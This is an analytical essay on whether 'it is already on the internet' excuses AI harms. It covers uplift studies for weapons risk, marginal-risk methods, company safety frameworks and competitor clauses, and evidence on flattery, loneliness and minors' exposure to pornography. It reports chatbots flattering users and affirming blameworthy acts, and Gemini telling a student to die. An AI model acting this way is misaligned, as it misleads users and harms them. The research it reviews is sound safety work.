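# Does "it is already on the internet" excuse everyday AI harms? Counterfactual reasoning about sexual content, harassment and persuasion

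## The argument that AI adds little to what the internet already offers

Chatbots and image generators sometimes produce material that hurts people, such as an explicit story for a child or a stream of insults aimed at a classmate. A common reply, the availability argument, is that the AI did little harm because the person could already have found the same material online. This argument rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the person had not used the AI or if the AI had refused. Researchers and AI companies have developed the reasoning most fully for a different class of danger, mainly biological weapons and cyberattacks, where they worry about how much a new model would add to the abilities of someone already intent on mass harm. Whether it also applies to more common harms, especially minors' exposure to sexual content and the harassment of individuals, depends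 on what it assumes. The assumptions are easiest to see in tests of AI models for weapons risks, because people have had to write them down there.

### How a test measures what a model adds

Before releasing their most capable models, AI companies test them for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster. The simplest such test, a dangerous-capability evaluation, scores the model's answers to hard questions in virology or computer security. A high score proves that the model has the knowledge, but not that having the model makes anyone more dangerous, since the same knowledge may be in textbooks and on public websites. Evaluators therefore compare the AI with a particular alternative, the baseline, and call a person's gain over that baseline uplift. Risk modellers also subtract a baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk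 first assuming that attackers get no significant benefit from AI, then assuming that every attacker uses it fully, and takes the difference as the marginal risk.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), one of the largest uplift studies so far, tested whether an unreleased language model helped non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, and the results fed into decisions about safeguards and release. They invited more than 7,000 people and got usable work from 527. For most of the weapon types, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not hold a degree in it. This ruled out complete beginners, who could not act on technical guidance, and experts, who could manage without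 the model and whose existing skill would have looked like uplift.

The researchers then split the participants into three groups. One group planned an attack with an ordinary search engine and no model. Another had the model from the start. The third planned with the search engine in one session and revised their plans with the model in a later one. This design separates help in drafting a plan from help in improving one, and a model may be good at only one of these. Sixty-seven specialists, some in the relevant sciences and some in terrorism and security, graded the plans without knowing which writers had used the model. At least four of them scored each plan for technical quality and chance of success, and another grader stepped in when the scores differed widely.

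The team decided in advance what would count as "material" uplift. A difference had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, amount to at least a tenth of the scale's range, and show up both when people drafted plans with the model and when they revised plans with it. The team found material uplift only for radiological weapons.

The graders also compared the model's instruction with that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in the field. They rated it at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. All four figures exceeded the 10% that the researchers had set as a warning sign. Expert-level instruction was about as common for chemical weapons as for radiological ones, yet the science in the chemical plans was no better than what people produced with a search engine.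 The model did help some participants with the practical side of revising a chemical plan, but not by enough to count. Evaluators who looked only at the model's answers would have found cause for concern in all four fields. Those who compared it with a search engine found cause for concern in only one, and no longer did in a repeat test after the developers changed the model's training and content filters.

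Nobody carried out any of the plans, so "chance of success" means the graders' estimate. Other trials have had different results. According to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, Mouton and colleagues at the research institute RAND found no significant uplift in 2024 with 15 teams, and OpenAI found at most a mild effect that year with 100 participants. Arora and colleagues reported in 2026 that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer, while Hong and colleagues, who put 153 novices into a real laboratory, found no significant gain on their main measure. The finding that AI adds little to a search engine is therefore specific to the model and task tested, and it can go out of date.

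### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest general statement of the method and predates most of these trials. It concerns models whose weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, anyone can download. Critics feared that such models would help criminals, since developers cannot monitor or take back downloaded copies. Kapoor and colleagues answered that researchers should estimate the marginal risk, which is how much these models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For example, a model may accurately describe dangerous pathogens, but the same information is on the public internet. Researchers who leave out that comparison can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Kapoor and colleagues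 add in a footnote that access to information may not be a major barrier to a biological attack, so interventions at later steps might be stronger.

Their procedure has six steps, which a scam email can illustrate.

1. Identify the threat: who would send the emails, with what resources, and how.
2. Establish the existing risk. Fraudsters wrote such emails long before language models.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
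4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those two starting points. If a filter catches a scam equally well whether a person or a machine wrote it, the model has added less than it seems.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study may still be sound, but that it does not on its own show that open models have increased the risk. A study that skipped the comparison also does not show that the increase is zero, which people who repeat the availability argument tend to forget.

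The method did not always favour the developers. It yielded a low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software flaws but a considerable one for sexual images of real people. The finding on software flaws dates from early 2024. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was reporting preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's highest danger threshold for cyberattacks.

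Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their six steps provide no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and cover only risks that somebody has already thought of. The definition is also limited for everyday harms because it covers only intentional misuse. If a chatbot hurts a user when nobody meant it to, there is no misuser whose options one could compare.

### The bar for severe harm

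Companies have built the same comparison into the rules by which they decide what they may release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the policy under which the maker of ChatGPT picks out the capabilities that need special safeguards. In version 2, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** Someone can trace a causal path from the AI to the harm.
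- **Measurable.** Testers have, or can build, evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could reach a very high bar, which OpenAI sets at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new.** Nobody can currently bring the outcome about with existing tools and without frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.
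- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

The net-new test turns the availability argument into a rule, worded more carefully than the slogan. OpenAI judges whether an outcome was already possible with existing tools at a given scale, for a given kind of attacker and at a given cost. A weapon that a state laboratory could already build would still be net new if AI put it within reach of a lone amateur. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as its example of existing tools and uses the same year in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High when it gives a novice meaningful help beyond unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

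Not every threshold includes such a comparison. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' cyber thresholds and finds that Google DeepMind's specifies a comparison with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's two describe only what a model can do. For cyberattacks, OpenAI therefore applies the counterfactual when it chooses what to track, but not when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

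Version 2 still seems to be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but in September it was still assessing Astra against version 2's wording of the cyber threshold, and it does not appear to have published a successor by early December 2026.

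Everyday harms are not severe enough to meet these criteria. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, gathered 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which an AI system contributed to harm. In one of them, from November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. That harm falls far short of thousands of people dead or gravely injured. It also falls far short of the much lower threshold in the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Even a thousand such conversations would not meet that threshold, because the deaths or losses must arise from a single incident and each conversation would be a separate one.

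OpenAI sets a high bar for severity because it wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size. It says that its other safety work covers lesser harms. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI reports on whether the model keeps to age-appropriate limits with users under 18. But a risk has to meet all five criteria, so OpenAI excludes one that is not severe enough, whether or not it is net new. (OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision, saying that it did not fit the criteria.) The absence of sexual content and harassment from these documents is therefore no evidence that AI adds little to them.

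### The argument in five premises

To get from "it is already on the internet" to "the AI did little harm", one needs all of the following:

1. Someone is seeking the harmful thing.
2. The thing is available elsewhere.
3. The person would get it there if the AI refused or did not exist.
4. It would do the same harm if it came from there.
5. Only the difference that the AI makes matters.

Taken literally, the slogan means only that the thing is available elsewhere. That is usually the easiest premise to prove, but proving it does not establish the others, though people often treat it as if it did. Explicit material may be one search away for every teenager with a phone, but a particular teenager might not have run that search on a particular evening. The last premise is a moral claim, which no experiment could establish.

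Uplift studies assume most of this list, which is reasonable for their purpose. Gupta and colleagues gave every participant an invented attacker's life story, with a motive and a target, so every participant was seeking the harmful thing. Those without the model had a search engine, a six-hour session and a facilitator to keep them working, so nobody would drop the task for something else. Graders applied the same scales to every plan, whichever tools its writer had used. The study measured how much better the plans were with the model. A null result in such a trial therefore does not show whether ordinary people, left to themselves, would have gone looking, because the researchers instructed participants to look.

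### The arithmetic

A small formula shows how the factual premises fit together. It is an expository device, and the numbers below are invented.

added harm = q(hA − s·hB)

Here q is the number of harmful episodes that involve the AI, and hA is their average harm. The substitution share, s, is the fraction of those episodes that would otherwise have happened by another route, and hB is the average harm of an episode by that route. The formula takes the total harm with the AI, q × hA, and subtracts the harm that would have happened without it, q × s × hB. Suppose that there are 1,000 episodes and that hB is one unit of harm.

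| Situation | s | hA | hB | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone would have gone elsewhere, and the harm is the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nine in ten would have gone elsewhere, and the AI's version is worse | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 | 600 |
| Nineteen in twenty would have gone elsewhere, and the AI's version is milder | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 | −150 |

The top row shows the availability argument as its defenders intend it. In the middle row their claim is still mostly true, since 900 of the 1,000 episodes would have happened without the AI, yet the AI raises total harm from 900 units to 1,500. Of the extra 600 units, 150 come from the 100 episodes that would not have happened without it. The other 450 come from people who would have found something harmful anyway but found something worse through the AI. Someone who asks only whether people would have found harmful material anyway misses those 450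 units, which are three quarters of the added harm.

The bottom row shows the case in the AI's favour. Fifty new episodes add 40 units of harm, but 950 people get something milder than they would have found elsewhere, which saves 190. Refusing those requests would therefore increase total harm. With these values, the AI reduces harm as long as more than 80% of users would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If the AI's version is more harmful than the alternative, it adds harm no matter how many users would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

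Availability affects the formula only by limiting how high s can be. s is zero if the material is available nowhere else, but it can be anything from zero to one even if the material is available everywhere. When nobody was seeking the material, none of the episodes would have happened without the AI, so s is zero and the AI adds all of the harm, however much similar material is on the internet.

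Anterola and colleagues use a similar calculation for cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI, and take the difference. In their main calculations, AI raises the number of attempts and, for some kinds of attack, the chance of success, but the harm of a successful attack stays fixed. That is a fair simplification for cybercrime, since a stolen million costs the victim a million whoever wrote the code. It would be much harder to justify for a conversation with a lonely fourteen-year-old, where the difference between hA and hB may be most of what matters. Even for cyberattacks, they describe their inputs as illustrative, and they judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

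Because the formula uses averages, its total could be zero even if the AI protects one group of people and hurts another. Like the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues, it also omits benefits and what people lose when a model refuses a harmless request.

### Why the argument suits a determined attacker

Suppose someone has decided to break into a company's network before consulting an AI, and lacks one piece of technical information. Such a person will put up with inconvenience, so if the information is public, a refusal delays them by an afternoon and s is close to 1. The information is also equally useful from any source, since an attacker can exploit a published software flaw whether they read about it on a security site or in a chat window. hA and hB are therefore equal, and the added harm is close to nothing. The refusal also affects every student and system administrator who asked the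 same thing for a good reason. For this person the factual premises hold, or nearly, and a company deciding whether to release a model has good reason to care about the difference the model would make.

The argument is easiest to accept for nuclear weapons. OpenAI notes that basic information on their design is public, but the knowledge needed to build a working one is extensive and classified, and fissile material is hard to obtain. A chatbot that repeats the public information therefore does little to help anyone build a bomb.

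The same test gives the opposite result when the attacker could not have found the missing piece elsewhere, because s falls towards zero and nearly all of the harm is added harm. OpenAI's newer document follows this logic in its tiers for weapons of mass destruction. The lowest tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, and the next covers help that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet. This test is much more useful than a list of forbidden topics because it can support either conclusion, and a company can see from it which evidence would change its decision.

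Even here, someone has to measure how much a model adds to what the internet already offers. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement needed to turn scattered public facts into a plan. In their radiological experiment, for example, participants without the model could search the whole internet and still wrote weaker plans than those who had it. The gap might have been smaller, or absent, if the researchers had given them the previous year's chatbot instead of a search engine.

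## What the AI is compared with

Comparing an AI with a search engine can give a different result from comparing it with last year's chatbot, because the two comparisons measure different things. Everyday harms allow more baselines than weapons do, because people go to chatbots for company and advice as well as for facts.

Suppose a chatbot assures a woman that she was right to skip her sister's wedding, and she decides not to apologise. One could compare that conversation with at least seven things.

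| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No exposure | Is she better or worse off than if she had never had the conversation? |
| Web search | What did the chatbot add to what she could have read by herself? |
| Tools from before modern AI | How much has AI as a whole changed things for people like her? |
| The best models already released | How much does this particular release change, given what is already out? |
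| A competitor's model | Would a stricter rule at this one company have made any difference? |
| A human confidant | Did she get better or worse advice than a friend would have given her? |
| A better-behaved version of the same AI | How much harm could the developer have prevented by building it differently? |

All of these questions are reasonable, and each can lead to a different verdict on the same conversation. The chatbot might be no worse than its competitors, somewhat worse than her best friend, and much worse than the same model with more careful training. It is a mistake to answer one question and present the result as the answer to another.

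### A baseline that rises with every release

When AI companies assess severe risks, they mostly compare a model with either the tools available before modern AI or the best models already released. A 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, calls these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines. It reviews developers' safety policies and finds the developers inconsistent about which baseline they mean. It warns that under a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe enough next to the last one while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

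Suppose that existing tools lead to 100 serious incidents a year, and that companies may release any model that raises this number by no more than 5% compared with the most dangerous model already available. Companies then release ten models, one after another, and each raises the number by the full 5%.

| Releases so far | Incidents per year | Increase over the previous model | Increase over pre-AI tools |
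|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 122 | 5% | 22% |
| 7 | 141 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |

Every release passes the post-AI rule, and nobody has miscalculated. The fourth model did add only about six incidents a year, but a rule that allowed an increase of at most 20% over pre-AI tools would have stopped it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls this problem "risk creep". It also sees drawbacks in a fixed baseline. A company that holds to the standards of 2023 may fall behind less careful rivals, and the world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2025 the Forum described its members' practice as mixed. Anthropic, for example, used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, but allowed itself to take competitors into account when deciding which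 safeguards to require.

### Clauses for when a rival is less careful

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed them in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. They found that at least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, refer explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. A company with such a framework could respond to a rival's weak safeguards by weakening its own.

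OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards in a similar case because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act on it. Meta went further by building the comparison into its basic definition, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not happen without that particular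 model. On a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could each fall below the threshold because the other exists, though Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the version of 24 February 2026 as substantially updated. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic is meant to be candid in these reports about a model's absolute risk even when the model adds little marginal risk. That seems the right remedy for a rising baseline, since readers then see both the absolute and the marginal risk.

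The case for such clauses is easy to see. If terrorists can already use a rival's unguarded model, expensive safeguards on one's own may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues accept the logic but doubt that companies can apply it. A company would have to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and that the rival's safeguards, some of them secret, really are weaker. Anthropic could not say for certain in May 2025 whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Even with perfect information, three more things must hold before the rival's lapse makes one's own safeguards pointless:

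- Bad actors must know about the rival's model. They may instead go to the most famous one.
- They must be able to switch to it easily, and an open model that someone has to install and run may put them off.
- They must gain nothing from using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. They also compare the practice with aviation, where a company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. A European transport principle instead uses comparison to set a minimum level of safety, requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

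### Krueger's objections, and the replies

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects marginal risk as a standard for developers. He imagines a laboratory that experiments on dangerous viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless would not make its conduct acceptable. He also thinks the standard works against cooperation, because developers should be agreeing not to build anything with an unacceptable risk.

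His other objections are practical. Only about three to ten companies build the most advanced models, so one company's share of the total risk should be between a third and a tenth. If the total is an unacceptable risk of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too. Developers can also stay under any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. In the example above, a stricter limit of 3% per release would achieve nothing if companies released twenty models that each added about 2.5%, because the total would still reach 163 incidents. Increases also add up across companies, so if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

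One reply to Krueger disputes his division of the total. Suppose that each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and that whichever builds it first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, far less than a third of the total, while the first alone accounts for 72 points. Krueger accepted that his calculation was too simple, because the same catastrophe cannot happen twice, but correctly noted that it becomes more accurate when the risks are smaller. If three developers each carried an independent 1% risk, the third would account for 0.98 of the total 2.97 percentage points, almost exactly a third. He also acknowledged that the developers' risks are not independent, since they all use similar technology,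 and that an extra competitor may make the others more reckless.

Another reply was that nobody at these companies justifies the work by its small marginal risk, and that people there believe their involvement improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticising the role that the concept of marginal risk plays in institutions and policy, regardless of individuals' motives.

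For everyday harms, the arithmetic in this exchange favours Krueger. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the tenth reckless developer may add little to the danger from the first nine. But Williams and colleagues point out that what they call accident risks, such as harmful health advice or a chatbot that assists a suicide attempt, grow with the number of people exposed. Suppose that two companies have ten million users each, and that a chatbot without safeguards seriously harms one user in 100,000. When the first company drops its safeguards, it harms 100 people. When the second follows, it harms another 100, even though an equally bad product was already on the market, because its users were not going to consult the first company's chatbot. A competitor's model is a fair baseline only for people who would have switched to it.

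### How the baseline can reverse a result

The baseline in a safety framework affects how much worse a model appears to make things, but in everyday use it can also determine whether the model makes things worse at all. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Ben Tappin uses recent experiments to make this case. One of his examples is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts adapted for mental health treatment. Over four weeks, its users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved more than those of a control group. But people in the control group knew they were on a waiting list, which may make symptoms worse, so Therabot might have looked less effective compared with a support group, or with people who received no treatment and weren't told about a waiting list. Still, a waiting list is a realistic comparison for some patients, who would otherwise wait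 months for treatment.

Studies of factual knowledge show the same pattern. In one that Tappin describes, people who explored US crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate views than people who looked nothing up, and their views were about as accurate as those of people who searched the web. Chatbots have done better than material written by scientific bodies in some experiments and worse in others. Tappin acknowledges that most of this research used models that are now old. Newer ones may do better.

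#### Flattery

Tappin mainly criticizes the public interpretation of a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and take their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, tested 11 models and reported that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Fortune (2026) described the figure as a comparison with "other humans", which a reader could easily take to mean friends and family.

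The human replies used for comparison came from strangers. For general requests for advice, the researchers used highly rated Reddit replies and answers by professional columnists. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had blamed. In one, the writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. A Reddit user replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up commendable.

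The percentage is misleading too, though in the opposite direction. The study reports the gap in percentage points, but an ordinary reader would take "49% more often" as a relative increase. On the general requests, humans approved of what the person had done in 39% of the replies that took a clear side, so that reader would expect the models to approve in about 58%. The models approved in about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The Decoder correctly describes the chart as showing the models between 38 and 55 points above the human line. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time, while the human rate was zero because of how the researchers picked the posts. On a third set, statements that mention harmful or dishonest acts, the models approved 47% of the time. The headline figure matches the average of the 48-point gap on the general requests and the 51% and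 47% rates on the other two sets.

Most replies, human and machine, took no clear side, and the main measure leaves them out. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the full counts for the general requests. Humans explicitly approved in about 12% of all their replies, GPT-4o in 19% and GPT-5 in 39%. Mistral-7B, a small model, approved slightly less often than the humans. Most of the models do tend to flatter, but how much depends a good deal on whether the replies that took no clear side are counted.

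In the experiments, the researchers compared one AI with another. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people were asked to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a version of GPT-4o told to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. The other half got a version told to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

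This is good evidence that a chatbot's attitude affects how people judge their own quarrels, but it does not show that talking to a flattering chatbot leaves people worse off than not talking to one. The flattering chatbot may have made people more self-righteous while the condemning one made them feel guiltier, and the experiments had no neutral version to separate the two effects. The researchers tried neutral replies and found that people often read them as approval. Few people would otherwise have turned to a chatbot instructed to condemn them. As Tappin notes, many would have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might flatter them less than the chatbot or more.

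A separate experiment in the same study used invented conflicts and 801 participants. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The replies were identical, and flattery worked equally well under either label. If this holds for real friends, a flattering reply does similar damage whoever sends it, and the overall harm depends on how often each source flatters and which one people consult. Neither the 49% figure nor the experiments show that.

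#### Loneliness

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot built on GPT-3, talking to a human stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting alone with their thoughts. Participants rated their loneliness before and after, with higher scores meaning more loneliness.

| 15 minutes of | People | Before | After | Change |
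|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot's benefit is nearly 12 points compared with doing nothing and under four compared with YouTube, and it disappears when the comparison is with a stranger. The YouTube group's improvement was not statistically significant, but with 37 people the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The researchers recruited 601 people and excluded about half for failing a comprehension question, which can bias the results. They report that the findings hold with those people included. In a follow-up, people who talked to a GPT-4 chatbot daily for a week were less lonely on most days than people who only filled in a short questionnaire.

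A longer experiment included a human alternative, and the chatbot did less well. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved mood more than the journal, but it reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Whether this chatbot appears to help therefore depends on the outcome measured and the alternative it is compared with.

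The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because De Freitas and colleagues mostly measured relief straight after a conversation, while the Canadian team measured loneliness after two weeks. The Canadian participants were also first-term students, who are surrounded by possible friends. A fellow student is the wrong baseline for someone with nobody to text, and Elizabeth Dunn, the Canadian study's senior author, suggests that chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as the elderly.

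### A fair baseline for an ordinary user

For a determined attacker, the fair baseline is the best other tool available, because the attacker will find it. An ordinary user will more likely do whatever is easiest, which may be to call a friend, open another app or go to bed. The baseline for ordinary users should therefore be what they would probably have done without the AI, even if better or worse options were within reach. This idea is familiar in workplaces. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MARIA* that an organisation must compare an AI system with the existing process before replacing that process. An organisation usually knows which process it is replacing, but nobody keeps a record of what a lonely person would have done without the AI.

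The baseline has to be a mixture, because different people would have done different things without the chatbot. In the loneliness example, suppose half of a chatbot's users would have watched videos, three in ten would have done nothing and two in ten would have talked to someone. Their loneliness would have fallen by about 1.5 points on average without the chatbot, against 6.8 with it, a difference of about five points. These shares are invented, and the result depends on them. The result is also an average, and the two in ten who gave up a human conversation gained nothing in that experiment. Over a fortnight, they lost something if the Canadian result applies to them.

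The mixture of alternatives must include doing nothing, especially when the user never asked for what the AI produced. If a chatbot turns a conversation about homework into a sexual one, the fair comparison is with a conversation that stayed on homework. The comparison must also cover enough time for the alternative to have its effect, since talking to a chatbot and talking to a friend may feel much the same after 15 minutes.

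The AI should also be compared, separately, with a better-behaved version of itself. Comparing it with the mixture shows whether people are better off with the chatbot than without it. But a company that has already decided to offer a chatbot also needs to know what harm its design choices cause, because a chatbot can be better than loneliness and still do avoidable harm. The experiments on flattery are nearly suited to this, but they should compare the flattering chatbot with an honest, tactful one that a developer might sell, rather than with one that condemns its users.

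The law has not settled what the AI should be compared with either. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to make people take harmful decisions they "would not have otherwise taken". Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies what "otherwise" refers to. The comparison could be with no AI, a different version of the same AI, or the other people and information in someone's life. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover.

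The everyday baseline can also drift, as the post-AI baseline does. Dunnigan Folk, who worked with Dunn on a year-long survey of chatbot use and loneliness among 2,000 adults, told 404 Media that the results were consistent with people talking to an AI instead of a person who "would have been a lot more rewarding". He cautioned that other changes in people's lives could explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use. But if people are replacing more rewarding conversations with chatbots, the alternatives get worse as more people do so. Tappin gives the example of a friend someone would have called, who is now busy with a chatbot too. A researcher who measured the alternatives then would find that many users had nobody to talk to, and would credit the chatbot with relieving loneliness that chatbots had helped cause. To detect this, researchers would need a record of how people spent their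 time before chatbots became common.

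## Whether minors would have found sexual material anyway

Part of that record exists for sexual material. Researchers have asked young people about pornography for years, and since 2023 governments have restricted access to it, so we can see what people do when one route closes. Both kinds of evidence bear on the substitution share, s, which people who use the availability argument usually assume is close to 1.

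Someone who says that a child "would have seen it anyway" may mean any of these:

- Sexual material exists online.
- This child could have got to it, given the phone, filters and passwords at home.
- This child would have got to it, at this age and about this often.

Only the last is a claim about s. A twelve-year-old with an unfiltered phone can reach almost anything on the internet but will look at very little of it in a given month.

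### How many children see pornography, and when

The main recent figures for England come from *Sex is kind of broken now* (2025), a report by the Children's Commissioner, a public official who represents children's interests. Of the people aged 16 to 21 surveyed for it, 70% had seen pornography online. On average they first saw it at 13, and 27% had seen it by the age of 11. Among those with special educational needs, 36% had seen it by 11. The American figures are similar or higher. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, cite a 2023 survey by Robb and Mann in which more than half of children said they had seen pornography before they were 13. In the same survey, 40% of boys and 24% of girls aged 13 to 17 said they had viewed it on purpose in the past week.

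The English figures rely on people's memories. People aged 16 to 21 in 2025 turned 11 between about 2015 and 2020, before chatbots were common, so the figure for 11-year-olds is a useful but slightly imprecise baseline.

In the same survey, 59% had come across pornography by accident and 35% had looked for it. The most common source was the social network X, where 45% had seen it, compared with 35% on dedicated pornography sites. Of the respondents aged 18 to 21, 58% had seen pornography showing strangulation before they turned 18, but only 6% had ever searched for it.

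The accident figure is weak evidence for the availability argument's claim that a chatbot adds little, because s counts only the episodes that would have happened in place of the one with the AI. If a boy stumbles on a video on X on Tuesday and a chatbot turns sexual with him on Thursday, Thursday's episode is an extra one, because he would have seen the video anyway. A refusal can send a child elsewhere only if the child is looking for sexual material. Seeing more pornography may do less harm to a child who has already seen some, but that is a claim about hA, the harm of the episode, and it might be wrong. A 17-year-old in the Commissioner's focus group thought that an accidental first sighting makes children curious and leads them to search later.

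For *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, used software to track what 701 children aged 8 to 14 did on their phones, tablets and computers for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. By then, UK law required pornography sites to check users' ages.

| Age | Opened a pornography site within 28 days |
|---|---|
| 8–9 | 5% |
| 10–12 | 7% |
| 13–14 | 13% |
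| All | 8% |

Not every child who opened a site saw pornography. Half of the visits lasted five seconds or less, and some children saw only a page asking them to prove their age. About 4% of all the children opened a site with no age check, where they most likely did see some. However, the study covers only pornography sites, not X or any other social network. It also leaves out games consoles, and the tracker stopped working when an iPhone user switched on a VPN (a virtual private network, which hides a device's location). The share of children who saw pornography somewhere that month could therefore be higher or lower than 8%.

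Still, the gap between 70% ever and 8% in a month shows how much depends on the period. Suppose a chatbot turns sexual with 100 eleven-year-olds picked at random. By the Commissioner's figures, about 73 would not yet have seen any pornography, and by Ofcom's, about seven would open a pornography site that month. For many of the 100, the chatbot would have brought the first exposure forward by years, but lifetime figures would not show this because most of them will have seen some pornography by 18.

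But children who ask a chatbot for explicit material are not a random sample. They probably resemble the 5% in Ofcom's study who reached a pornography site through a search engine, which suggests that they were looking for one. Estimating s for them requires knowing what people who want pornography do when they meet a barrier.

### What Americans did when Pornhub closed

Louisiana's age-verification law took effect in January 2023. By January 2026, 25 states had active laws like it, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Pornhub, the largest pornography site, responded by blocking all users, including adults, in most of those states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Researchers could therefore observe what happened when one popular site became unavailable while very similar ones stayed open.

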